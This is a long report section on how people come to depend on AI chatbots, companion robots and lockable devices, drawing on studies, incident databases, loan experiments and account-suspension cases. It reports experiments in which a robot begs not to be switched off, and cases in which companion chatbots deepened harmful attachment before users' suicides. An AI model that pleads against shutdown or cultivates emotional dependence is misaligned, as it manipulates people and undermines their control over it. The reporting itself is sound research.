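Both trials gave recruits a chatbot. A more direct test of dependence would be to take a chatbot away from people who had chosen it and built a routine around it, which neither trial did. Companies do this fairly often when they close a service or alter a model, and some of their users have described what followed.

When the companion app Soulmate shut down abruptly in 2023, its users mourned their AI partners. That year, users of Replika, another companion app, described a crisis when their companions began refusing sexual role-play. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reported on a new study in which some users grieved when an update changed an AI companion's personality.

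Distress after an update that changes a chatbot's personality is better evidence of attachment than distress during an outage. After the update, the app still answers questions, so a user who grieves has lost little except the character they were fond of. An outage removes both the character and the help, so a student who panics when a chatbot goes down the night before a deadline may have no feelings for it. If the chatbot also unlocked her front door, the outage would give her another reason for distress.

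Researchers have also collected 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to a chatbot or feared they were. According to Neuroscience News, the posts fell into three main groups: role-play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and endless rounds of questions and answers. Role-play was the most common, according to PsyPost, and many users described failed attempts to quit and distress when they could not use the chatbot.

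These posts show that conversation with a chatbot can create enough dependence to disrupt some people's work, study and relationships. We can't estimate from them how many people are affected, because the researchers selected posts by people who already believed they had a problem. The people who struggled to stop asking the chatbot questions resemble the self-described dependent users in Milton and colleagues' survey, few of whom used chatbots for companionship.

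### How common it is

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for emotional support range from about 3% to almost half, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial said beforehand that they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship.

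Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported that about a third of adults who use generative AI use it for mental health support. Among those in severe psychological distress, almost half do. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reported that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England said they used chatbots for this purpose.

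The student survey included students who never use AI, and "mental health support" is a narrower category than companionship or social interaction. A teenager who chats with an invented character every night might not consider it mental health support. The low figure for students therefore does not show that teenagers are less drawn to chatbots than adults are.

None of these figures measures dependence, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice after a bad day might not miss it if it were gone. The student survey comes closest, since it also asked about alternatives. Nearly all the students who used chatbots for support also got help from friends, family or professionals. These are alternatives in Emerson's sense, so most of the students were probably not very dependent on the chatbot. But about two-thirds of these students wanted more support than they had, which suggests the other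 sources were not enough.

If the daily users in the British survey are the group most at risk, strong attachment to a chatbot is probably uncommon among adults in general. But more than a billion people now use AI, so even a small percentage would be a great many people. The 23% with a dependency profile describes the direction of two trends during a month of conversations that researchers scheduled, and many of the people in that group may have forgotten the chatbot by the following week. The figure should therefore not serve as an estimate of how many people are dependent on chatbots.

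### Dependence in reports of AI failures

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases, each involving a person and a deployed AI agent. The paper's definition of "agent" includes companion chatbots. One of the twelve kinds of failure it identifies is unhealthy dependency, in which people come to rely on an agent for emotional support, for judgement, or for tasks they used to manage themselves. This appears in 54 of the 695 incidents.

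The researchers also recorded each agent's autonomy. It was low in 49 of the 54 cases, meaning the person took part in every step, as in a conversation. One of these involved a Belgian man who became dependent on a companion chatbot over six weeks. The chatbot reinforced his anxiety about the climate, and he later died by suicide. Another involved a 14-year-old boy who withdrew from family and friends during ten months of attachment to a Character.AI companion, and who also died by suicide. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot fueled his attachment.

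Wang and colleagues conclude that emotional dependency does not require the agent to have any autonomy, and that "repeated conversation is enough to produce it". The cases partly support this, because neither chatbot controlled anything its user needed. But the cases do not show that conversation would have had the same effect on someone in different circumstances, and a database of harm does not include users who talked just as much without being harmed.

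Only five of the 54 cases involved an agent that took the lead. The researchers' example is a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last drive, Autopilot steered for 37 of the 41 minutes before the car drove under a truck crossing the highway. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

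The driver's practical reliance on the system was dangerous, but the system had no leverage over him. He could have steered the car himself at any moment, and he had been warned to be ready to. His reliance grew because the system had worked so well for so long. This can happen with any automatic system, whether or not the user has an alternative.

Dependency appears in about 11% of the low-autonomy cases (49 of 453) and 2% of the high-autonomy ones (5 of 242). Wang and colleagues do not infer from this that agents which act create less dependence than chatbots, because the databases contain what the press and the public noticed. The press reports a death after a romance with a chatbot, but not a man who can no longer plan a journey without his assistant. Agents that act for people have also been in wide use for less time than chatbots, and dependence can take months to develop.

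Autonomy is a poor proxy for control of access. The researchers rated autonomy as low in a case where an Alexa speaker played loud music in an empty flat until the police unplugged it, and as high in one where an AI program spent a week answering strangers' questions on Reddit. A smart lock that opens only on command would presumably rate as low, though its owner may need it every day. The 54 cases therefore establish that dependence occurs without control of access, but they can't show whether control would increase it.

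### Whether to call it attachment or addiction

Some psychologists think researchers have been using the words "attachment" and "addiction" too freely. Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, and concluded that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reported on the review in December.

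The argument depends on how attachment and addiction are defined. In classic attachment theory, which psychologists also apply to the bond between a child and a parent, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort in distress, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Enjoying a chatbot's company meets none of these four conditions by itself. Addiction requires that a person lose control of a habit, let it crowd out other parts of life, or continue despite real harm, so frequent use or a need for reassurance is not enough.

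These distinctions matter because the same behavior can help one person and harm another. In a survey of students who used Replika, one of the 12 studies, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderately supported by the chatbot. Some described it as a relief. A clinician who called all of them addicted would be mistaking comfort for a symptom of addiction. Other research that Dolan cites suggests that a narrower group is at risk. People who worry a lot about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly when they saw the AI as humanlike.

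The review has its own weaknesses. It is a narrative review, so its authors interpreted the studies without combining their results statistically. They had lost the detailed records of their original search and had to recheck the included studies, and they do not present the final 12 as a complete set. Those 12 cover systems as different as physical robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models. More fundamentally, a lack of proof in 12 studies does not show that attachment and addiction never occur.

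Kirk and colleagues' trial only partly meets the stricter definition of attachment. It measured distress at separation directly. Wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions is a reasonable sign of turning to it for comfort, and perhaps of wanting to stay close. The researchers did not ask whether the chatbot gave anyone the confidence to explore. They also could not have detected a loss of control, because they set the length and timing of the sessions and paid people to attend. The Reddit posts do describe a loss of control, but they are people's own accounts, with no clinical assessment.

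For Maria's case, the looser meaning of attachment, a felt bond, is more useful than the clinical one, because a provider could influence her through her fondness for its chatbot even if no psychologist would diagnose anything. But the stricter definition is still useful for deciding how to measure that fondness. Once the AI also opens her front door, she will return to it every evening whether or not she cares for it, so her return no longer shows attachment. A researcher would learn more by giving her a key and seeing whether she still stopped to talk to the AI.

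## What a physical body adds

If Maria grew fonder of her AI after it began driving her to work, the reason might be its control of the car or the fact that she could now see and touch it. Robots that control nothing their owners need can help separate these explanations, and the Familiar is meant to be such a robot. Banino reports that when Colin Angle presented it, he said the next era of robotics was about "machines that can build and sustain human connection". The Familiar is not yet on sale, so the evidence comes from laboratory robots and older products.

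### The same robot in the room and on a screen

Most experiments on the effect of a body compare a robot in the room with an image of a robot. For example, half the participants might play a game with a robot on the table, while the other half play it with a video or animation of it that says the same things. Images are cheaper than robots, so researchers have a practical reason to ask whether people respond to both the same way.

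*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 of these experiments. People found robots more persuasive, viewed them more favorably and did better at tasks with them when the robots were in the room than when they were on a screen. But when a physical robot and an animated character both appeared on a screen, people responded to them alike. Li concluded that the robot's presence in the room matters more than its having a body. If so, an AI that speaks from a lock on Maria's front door might benefit from being there, but a chatbot would not benefit from a picture of a robot beside its name.

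Ten years later, *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for robots in the room. This meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies, examined whether people saw the robot as humanlike (anthropomorphism), whether it felt like a real social partner (social presence), and how engaged they were with it. It covers 34 studies, with 9 to 11 remaining for each outcome after outliers were removed.

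| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Size of average correlation | Far end of the 95% interval | Variation beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 75% |

A correlation of 0 would mean that having the robot in the room rather than on a screen made no difference. None of the averages differed significantly from 0. The fifth column gives roughly the largest difference that the data leave plausible. For social presence and engagement, this is large by the standards of psychology, so the analysis does not show that a body has no effect on them.

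The two reviews disagree partly because of their methods. Li looked at the direction of each result. This allows a reviewer to include experiments that report few numbers, but a slight advantage among 20 students can then count as much as a large one among 200. Esterwood and colleagues used the size of each effect and the number of participants, which is the better way to estimate an average, but they could include only studies that reported enough numbers to calculate an effect size.

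The two reviews also measured different outcomes. Li's review covered persuasion, which Esterwood and colleagues did not analyze. Someone could be more inclined to take advice from a robot on the desk without finding it any more humanlike, so both reviews could be right. Persuasion is the more important outcome for the question of leverage.

The averages should be read with caution because, as the last column of the table shows, results vary between studies by more than chance would produce. Suppose older people enjoy exercising beside a robot much more than exercising with a video of it, while students find the robot's motors irritating and prefer the video. The average effect could be close to zero even though the robot's presence matters to both groups. Esterwood and colleagues tested whether the results depended on showing the image on a flat screen or in virtual reality. For engagement,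 they also tested whether questionnaires gave different results from observed behavior. Neither explained the variation. Until the cause is known, the average is a poor guide to how Maria would respond to a particular robot in her home.

Another meta-analysis, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, examines whether people accept a robot more readily when it is in the room. It covers 30 studies with 1,944 participants, and its measures of acceptance include trust, enjoyment, intention to use the robot and actual use. The average correlation was 0.07 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.16). This interval is much narrower than those for social presence and engagement, which makes a large average effect on acceptance unlikely. Neither intention to use nor actual use, the measures closest to dependence, showed a significant effect. But the results again varied between studies for reasons that the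 analysis could not identify.

A robot on a screen still has a visible body, and often a face and gestures, while the chatbot on Maria's phone may have none of these. Most of these experiments therefore tested a smaller difference than the one between her chatbot and a robot. Most also lasted minutes or at best weeks, which is too short to detect a bond that takes months to form.

### A robot and a chatbot in students' homes

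*Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025), a University of Southern California study, directly compared a robot with a chatbot. The researchers asked students to do daily exercises based on a therapy that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. GPT-3.5, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, guided every student. For 14 students, a small robot with a gray crocheted cover read the model's messages aloud. The robot turned its head as it spoke and, while waiting for an answer, moved its head gently up and down as if breathing. The other 12 used a chatbot without a robot.

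For 15 days, the students did the exercises where they lived, and the second week was optional. Trained annotators read the transcripts and judged how intimate each reply was and whether the student was actively engaged. This table compares the first and last days.

| Share of replies | Robot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed intimate opinions, judgments or emotions | rose from 27% to 42% | fell from 20% to 12% |
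| Showed active engagement | rose from 84% to 90% | fell from 79% to 69% |

The difference between the trends was statistically significant in both rows, but students did not differ significantly in how readily they disclosed intimate facts about themselves. The robot seems to have affected how much they said about their feelings in particular.

The study had only 26 students, so a few talkative people could have changed these averages considerably. The robot also added a voice, and the research team helped set it up in students' homes, so its body was not the only difference. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used a voice chatbot became no more dependent than people who typed. This suggests that a voice alone has little effect, although that trial did not measure intimate disclosure. The model could also partly explain why interest in the chatbot fell. GPT-3.5 was already old by 2025,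 and a more capable model might have kept the students interested without a robot.

If a physical body encourages people to talk about their feelings, it could increase dependence indirectly. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics came to rely on the chatbot more than people who debated policy. Kian and colleagues did not measure dependence. All three of their outcomes concern what students said during sessions, and telling a robot about your feelings is not the same as depending on it. The number of optional sessions students chose to do would have been a better sign of a wish to return. The researchers also excluded applicants whose questionnaire answers indicated depression, and these people might have relied more on either system.

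Other comparisons of robots with everyday devices give mixed results. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of robots that adapt to their users, describes an experiment that found no difference in trust between a robot and a smart speaker. After the devices made mistakes, however, participants were more willing to keep using the robot. In healthcare, people followed a robot's instructions more often than a tablet's and trusted the robot more.

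The finding about mistakes is the most relevant to dependence, because someone who forgives a device's failures will be slower to look for a replacement, even if they never say they trust it more. Andriella and colleagues suggest that people may see a robot's adaptations to them as intentional or caring, which could make them easier to influence. This could plausibly explain some of these results.

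### When a robot asks to stay on

Several experiments have tested whether people will leave a robot switched on because it asks them to. The robot cannot reward participants or withhold anything they need, so they have no practical reason to comply.

In 2007, the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues had people play a game with a robot, told them that switching it off would erase its memory and personality, and then had them switch it off. Everyone did, but they hesitated about three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable during the game.

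Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested whether a robot's plea discourages people from switching it off. In Germany, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled it. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For a randomly chosen half, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

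Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. Because the researchers assigned the plea at random, we can be confident that it changed some people's decisions. Some who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or worried about pressing the wrong button.

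Horstmann and colleagues also randomly varied the robot's manner. The friendly version joked and talked about its birthday, while the other kept strictly to the task. Friendliness did not significantly change how many people left the robot on, but only 14 people in total did, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Among people who heard the plea and still switched the robot off, those who had met the task-focused version hesitated longer, 14 seconds on average compared with 6. The researchers suggest that an emotional plea from such a machine surprised people, in which case a long pause does not necessarily indicate attachment.

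In Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, the experimenter told 106 students in Hungary to turn off a Nao robot when they finished a task with it. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Of the 106 students, 35 (33%) left it on.

This percentage is similar to Horstmann and colleagues' 30%, but it is harder to interpret because every student heard the plea, leaving no comparison group without it. The 35 also seem to include students who told the experimenter they did not know what to do, which is not the same as obeying the robot. Students who felt tense after the plea, or uncomfortable with the robot, were more likely to leave it on, so unease may explain some of the compliance that looks like affection.

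Őrsi and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of students who left a robot on after working with it as equals (34%), supervising it (28%) or only talking to it (36%). They had expected the robot to be more persuasive as an equal partner than as a subordinate. These roles gave the robot little real power, unlike those in experiments where a robot can hand out rewards and penalties.

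These experiments show that a machine can change what some people do without controlling anything they need, but they do not show that its body is the reason. No group received the same plea from a chatbot, which might have worked just as well. Participants' choice to leave the robot on is also weak evidence of dependence, because they gave up almost nothing by doing so and had known the robot for only a few minutes.

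People can also set aside their sympathy for a robot when a person in charge tells them to. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants gave a robot what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. All of them followed the experimenter's instructions up to the maximum shock, although they felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot. In another experiment, everyone who was told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so.

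### The end of Moxie

Children who owned a robot called Moxie had much longer to grow attached than people in these experiments. The American company Embodied released Moxie in 2020 to teach children aged 5 to 10 social skills such as taking turns and managing emotions. It was 15 inches tall, had an animated face, and could play games, tell jokes and hold open-ended conversations, according to Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'*. Moxie did not control a door or a bank account. It needed a constant connection to AI on remote servers that Embodied paid for.

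In December 2024, Embodied, which made AI robots for children, announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the robots, which had sold for $799, would probably stop working within days and that the company could not offer refunds. Some parents posted videos of themselves telling their children the news.

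Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told families that Moxie would lose all its interactive functions without the servers. Parents who had bought the robot on credit would have to contact the lender about the remaining payments. The company included a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children, and noted that its terms allowed it to end the service at any time without notice.

A physical body may make this kind of dependence harder to notice. People who pay a monthly fee for a chatbot can see that they are renting a service. A family that paid $799 for a robot may reasonably think they own it, even though the company can make it useless by switching off a server.

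The closing notice had said that nobody could run Moxie's functions locally, but a group of the company's former engineers later produced OpenMoxie, software that let owners do so with a computer at home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told families to install an update on the robot before the servers closed, warned that the company could not provide technical support, and directed questions to a Reddit forum. The servers closed on January 30, 2025, according to *What Happens When Robots Die?*, and robots with the update could still offer some features, such as daily missions and reading activities. In Emerson's terms, OpenMoxie reduced dependence on Embodied, but mostly for families who could run their own server and had heard about the update in time.

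We do not know how many children grieved for Moxie or for how long. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 American adults four video clips of distressed children and asked who was responsible. The adults most often named the company and were almost evenly divided over whether the service should continue. The researchers did not survey the affected families, and they chose the clips because they showed distress, which left out children who were not upset.

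Yang and colleagues argue that people form deeper bonds with physical robots than with chatbots. Children's distress at losing their Moxie robots cannot establish this, because adults also mourned when the companion app Soulmate closed, and nobody has compared children who lost a robot with similar children who lost a chatbot. Moxie also had a face and a voice and had talked with children for years, any of which could have contributed to their distress.

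A robot's body remains in the home after people stop interacting with it. Yang and colleagues describe a study that followed 19 families with reading robots for four years. Eighteen kept the robot after their children had outgrown it, and they continued to charge it and display it in places that mattered to them. This suggests that affection for a robot can outlast its usefulness. It is weaker evidence of dependence, since families also keep old teddy bears they could easily do without.

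## What control of a needed good does without a relationship

Owners can feel affection for a robot that controls nothing they need. The best evidence on the opposite case, control without affection, comes from Uganda, where a company could remotely switch off the lights of a household that missed a loan payment.

### A loan secured by the lights

Fenix International sold small solar systems that could run LED lamps and a radio and charge phones. Customers paid in installments by mobile phone, and if a payment was late, the battery stopped supplying electricity until they paid. Lenders call this a lockout. Once customers had paid off the system, they could borrow cash for school fees if they let Fenix use the lockout again to enforce the new loan.

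Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, measured how much this power changed what borrowers did. They took 3,300 customers who had shown interest in a loan and randomly assigned them to four groups:

- **Secured.** Fenix offered a loan and would lock the solar system when a payment was late.
- **Unsecured.** Fenix offered the same loan without the lock.
- **Surprise.** Fenix offered the loan with the lock, but customers who accepted it later learned that the lock would not apply.
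- **Control.** Fenix made no offer.

The loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings ($81), about 6% of an average household's annual income. Borrowers paid a deposit of 50,000 shillings, had a week of free electricity, and then owed 3,000 shillings a day for 100 days.

Of the households the call center reached, 51% took the unsecured loan and 44% took the secured one. After 200 days, 47% of unsecured borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 66% of secured borrowers.

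The lock could have raised repayment by making people pay who otherwise would not have, or by discouraging people who expected trouble paying from borrowing. The surprise group separates these explanations because its members, like the secured borrowers, had agreed to the lock but never faced it. Any difference in repayment between these two groups must therefore come from the lock's effect on behavior. After 150 days, secured borrowers had repaid an average of 70% of the principal, compared with 57% for unsecured borrowers. Of the 13-point difference, about 9 points came from changed behavior and about 4 from who took the loan. Gertler and colleagues summarize the split as two-thirds and one-third, but this is only a rough division because the smaller part was not statistically significant on its own.

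Forgetfulness is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Losing light at home might remind people that they owe money, but every borrower also received text messages before, on and after the due date.

Gertler and colleagues describe the borrower's choice with a simple rule. A household that has the money will pay if

*λv ≥ p*

Here *v* is what the electricity is worth to the household, *λ* is the share of that value it loses when the system locks, and *p* is the payment. Suppose a day's electricity is worth 4,000 shillings to a family and the payment is 3,000. A complete lock (*λ* = 1) would cost the family 4,000 shillings, more than the payment, so it would pay. A lock that removed only half the value (*λ* = 0.5) would cost 2,000, so the family would not pay. A good kerosene lamp would also weaken the lock by lowering *v*, much as a spare key lowers what Maria loses when her AI will not open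 the door. Borrowers also had other reasons to repay, such as staying eligible for the next loan, which helps explain why almost half repaid without a lock.

The lock did not always get borrowers to pay. A third of secured borrowers had not repaid in full after 200 days, and the median household with a secured loan had its system locked on 50 of those days. Some of these households presumably had no money. Others may have chosen to go without light that evening, which the contract allowed. Fenix was also asking for payments that borrowers had already promised, so the experiment cannot show how they would have responded to a new and unwelcome demand, such as a higher price.

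Still, these households had finished paying for their solar systems, and Fenix used the systems to collect on loans for school fees. This fits Emerson's point that power that comes from one need can extend to other matters.

### People who can see the lock coming

Households were less likely to take the secured loan, which supports the sceptic's claim that people are wary of visible power. Those with the most to lose were the wariest. The researchers asked households how much they would pay to unlock their system for an extra day, and those who named the highest amounts were significantly less likely to accept a loan with the lock than one without it. The other households accepted both about equally often.

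An earlier survey in Uganda found a stronger reaction. According to Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts*, researchers explained to 1,327 people how they could buy a solar system in small installments, and 63% said this made them more interested in having one. When the researchers added that the company could switch the system off, that share fell to 40%, a drop of 23 points compared with 7 in the experiment. Fenix's customers were already familiar with the lock because they had used a lockable system and paid it off, and people also tend to object more freely in a survey than when someone is offering them $81.

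Some respondents thought lockouts were counterproductive, because a family without light has to spend money on kerosene that could have gone towards the loan. Sun-Connect also describes a borrower called Harima, who understood the terms but felt ashamed when her lights went out because all her neighbors could tell she had no money that day.

The Ugandan borrowers learned about the loan and the lock in the same phone call, and could turn down both. Someone who connects a voice assistant to a front door is thinking about convenience, and may never consider what would happen to the door if the company closed the account. Wariness protected some households in Uganda, but a person who hadn't considered this risk would become wary too late, if at all.

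### What borrowers gained

Fenix probably wouldn't have offered the loan without the lock, because unsecured loans were highly unprofitable. Before the experiment began, the researchers had agreed to compensate Fenix for whatever it lost on each unsecured loan compared with the average secured loan. In the version of the study published in 2024, Gertler and colleagues estimated that the lock raised the lender's annual rate of return by 49 percentage points.

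Being offered a loan also increased schooling, as intended. In a typical household with three school-age children, it raised the share of children enrolled from 88% to 91% and school spending per child by 26%. The researchers found no sign that borrowers had to sell belongings or coped worse with financial shocks. However, the median borrower paid 92% annual interest, which is high but in line with other small loans in Uganda.

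Competition partly determines how much of the benefit reaches the borrower. *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing* (2025) examines a lender in Mexico that sells smartphones on credit and locks them when a payment is late. Nearly 29,000 customers took part in an experiment that varied prices and down payments. The researchers estimated from their choices that access to this credit was worth as much to customers as a 3.4% rise in income. The estimate compares this credit with no credit at all, so it is too high for anyone who could have borrowed elsewhere.

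The lender did far better, with annual returns of 143% to 201%. It faced little direct competition at the time, and the researchers calculated that customers would have gained 79% more if competition had pushed its return down to 25%. In Gertler and colleagues' model, too, a lender without competitors charges more as its lock becomes more effective, so a stronger lock can leave people worse off if they would have got the loan anyway.

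### Cars that will not start and phones that lock

Lenders in the United States have equipped more than two million vehicles with devices that can stop them from starting, mostly for borrowers with poor credit. *Vehicle Monitoring and Collection Technology* (Elvy, 2024) describes a driver in Georgia whose car would not start in 2022. The driver needed a towing company and a mechanic to find the cause, which was a device the lender had required as a condition of the loan.

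These devices also stop cars whose owners have done nothing wrong. In 2023 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, sued USASF Servicing for wrongly disabling cars at least 7,500 times. The regulator alleged that the company had explicitly promised the borrower not to do so on at least 1,500 occasions. It also alleged that the company set off warning tones more than 71,000 times in the cars of people who were not in default or were already discussing their payments. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) lists the same practice among the abuses that CFPB examiners have found at auto lenders.

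*CFS Bites of the Month* (Covington, Buiteweg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the regulator won a $42 million judgment in January 2025. The order put the harm from each wrongly disabled car at $500 and from erroneous warning tones at $100 a day. The company, by then defunct, had not defended the case.

Ford has filed for a patent on a milder form of pressure, a way to switch off the air conditioning, stereo or cruise control when a driver falls behind on a car loan. Voice assistants in cars now operate air conditioning and music, among other functions.

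India has written the most detailed rules on lockouts. Directions that the Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued in August apply from January 1, 2027, and allow a bank to lock a phone, tablet or laptop only under these conditions:

- The bank's loan paid for the device, the contract clearly permits locking, and the bank is collecting that loan and no other.
- Restrictions begin no earlier than 30 days after a missed payment and increase gradually. The full set, including any block on outgoing calls, must wait until 60 days.
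- Incoming calls, text messages and emergency calls always work, and the restrictions do not stop the borrower from doing their job.
- The bank lifts the restrictions within an hour of receiving the money. If it is late, or had no right to lock the device, it pays the borrower 250 rupees an hour, up to the amount of the loan.

The central bank's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on Conduct of Regulated Entities* (2026) announced companion directions for non-bank finance companies. The first condition would rule out Fenix's arrangement if the device were a phone, because Fenix enforced a different debt through a product that customers had paid for.

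The Mexican estimates suggest that India's rules will have mixed effects on borrowers. In the researchers' model, letting customers miss a set number of payments before the phone locked made them 5% to 14% better off. Locking only some functions made them worse off, because more people would stop paying and the lender would charge everyone more. There is some sign that more people stopped paying in India after the central bank restricted phone locking in late 2024. Late payments on phone loans then rose 20% month on month, according to Storyboard18's *RBI device blocking clampdown triggers 20% monthly rise in smartphone loan defaults*, but the figure comes from the founder of a debt-collection company, who has an interest in the subject.

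### Staying because leaving costs too much

Lock-in gives a provider leverage even if it never switches anything off. A customer who thinks only about money and effort stays if

*monthly gain from leaving × number of months < switching cost*

where the number of months is how far ahead the customer looks. The same inequality gives the provider's room for maneuver. If leaving costs $120 and customers look a year ahead, the provider can make its service up to $10 a month worse than a rival's before they go. The economists Paul Klemperer and Joseph Farrell, whose work *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) cites, showed that switching costs of this kind soften competition and entrench firms that already have customers.

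Chatbots seem fairly easy to leave. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people who use AI assistants, found that they typically kept two or three and chose between them according to the task. The respondents had a strong interest in technology, so other users may switch less readily. Market figures also suggest that people switch. Between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57% to 42%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Some of that drop reflects new users who chose another app, but ChatGPT's own number of daily American users also fell four months in a row.

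People can quickly leave a chatbot when they are annoyed. On February 28, 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War, the number of Americans who deleted the ChatGPT app was 295% higher than the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). That figure is relative to an ordinary day's deletions, so it is little guide to what share of users left. Even ChatGPT, which kept users better than its competitors, had a churn rate (the share of users who stop using an app over a given period) of 25%, which few landlords or banks could survive. Claude and Grok tied for second at 36%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

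A chatbot is hard to replace mainly because of the information it has about its user. One man interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because he did not want to train another model from scratch. He said Gemini knew that he was crazy about birds, "but Claude would just think I'm a weirdo." Dorri and Zwick expect the difficulty of switching to be partly psychological when a user has shared confidences, and to shrink if people can take their history with them.

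In 2026, people can largely move what one chatbot knows about them to another. In March, Google announced a tool that brings a person's preferences, relationships and other personal details into Gemini from other AI apps (*Make the switch*, 2026). Users can also upload their old conversations from ChatGPT or Claude, which may take up to a day (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). Moving from ChatGPT to Claude is cruder, as the user asks ChatGPT to summarize what it remembers and pastes the summary into Claude (Engadget, *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*). The bird lover could tell Claude about the birds this way in a few minutes, although a summary would probably lose some of what made the old conversations feel familiar.

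These tools move only text, so if Maria's AI also runs her home, she would still have to connect its replacement to her door, her car and her bank.

### What it would cost Maria to leave

The next table compares the cost of leaving in Maria's two situations. The amounts are invented, except the $249 for a lock, which is the price of the one Ring has announced. In this example, her lock and car work only with her current provider, and she has 12 regular payments to move, at 15 minutes each, with her time worth $20 an hour. She misses one payment and pays a $35 late fee, and getting to work costs her an extra $150 until she finds another car service.

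| | Leaving the chatbot | Leaving the household system |
|---|---|---|
| Moving memories and correcting mistakes | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Buying and fitting a new front-door lock | none | 2 hours and $249 |
| Arranging another way to get to work | none | 2 hours and $150 |
| Moving regular payments | none | 3 hours and $35 |
| **Total** | **3 hours, or $60** | **10 hours and $434, or $634** |

Suppose a competitor's service is worth $10 a month more to her and she looks a year ahead, so she would gain $120 by switching. She would leave the chatbot, which costs her $60 to switch from, but keep the household system, which costs $634. The chatbot's provider can let its service become worth only $5 a month less to her than a rival's before she leaves ($60 ÷ 12), while the household system's provider can let the gap reach about $53 ($634 ÷ 12).

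Most of this difference comes from the assumption that her equipment works with only one provider. If she could reconnect the lock to another assistant in half an hour and keep using the same car, the cost of leaving would fall to 6.5 hours and $35, or $165 in total. The provider's margin would then be about $14 a month. The payments would still make the household system harder to leave than the chatbot, but by much less.

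The example leaves out affection, which could make either system harder to give up. It also assumes that Maria faces each nuisance only once and weighs it calmly. People often put off a tedious afternoon of phone calls for years, even when they know the calls would benefit them, so the real margins could be wider.

### When a company closes the account

If Maria switches services, she can fit the new lock before she cancels the old service, but she cannot plan for a suspension. Two customers of large technology companies have described what a suspension is like.

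Brandon Jackson used Amazon's Alexa to control the devices in his home. On May 25, 2023, he found that his Echo speakers had signed out and that he could not get into his Amazon account. In *A Tale of Unwanted Disruption*, he writes that an Amazon executive told him a delivery driver had reported hearing racist remarks from his doorbell. Nobody had been home, and Jackson's cameras showed that the doorbell had played an automatic message, "Excuse me, can I help you?", as the driver walked away wearing headphones. Jackson sent Amazon the video at once but did not get his account back until May 31. Amazon later said that he "did not act inappropriately", according to Fox Business' *Amazon customer claims company locked him out of smart home devices*.

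The complaint was about a delivery, but Jackson lost voice control of his house because one account covered both. He argued that Amazon could have stopped his deliveries while it investigated and left the rest alone. The damage was smaller than some headlines implied, because most of his devices ran on equipment inside the house and he switched to Apple's assistant, Siri, for the week. He still sometimes called for Alexa out of habit.

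In December 2025, Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian author of books on programming for Apple devices, tried to redeem a $500 Apple gift card he had bought from a major retailer. The code failed, and Apple soon closed the account he had used for about 25 years. He wrote on his site, hey.paris (2025), that his iPhone and laptop still partly worked, but his iPad, watch and speaker had become useless. He could not download his family photographs. Support staff would not tell him why the account was closed, and said that escalating the case would not change the outcome.

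It did change once the press took an interest. Apple's executive relations team restored the account on December 18 and told him that someone appeared to have redeemed the card before he tried it. heise online's *Apple account blocked* also reported the lockout and its resolution. Buttfield-Addison had an audience and friends inside Apple, and a customer with neither might have waited much longer.

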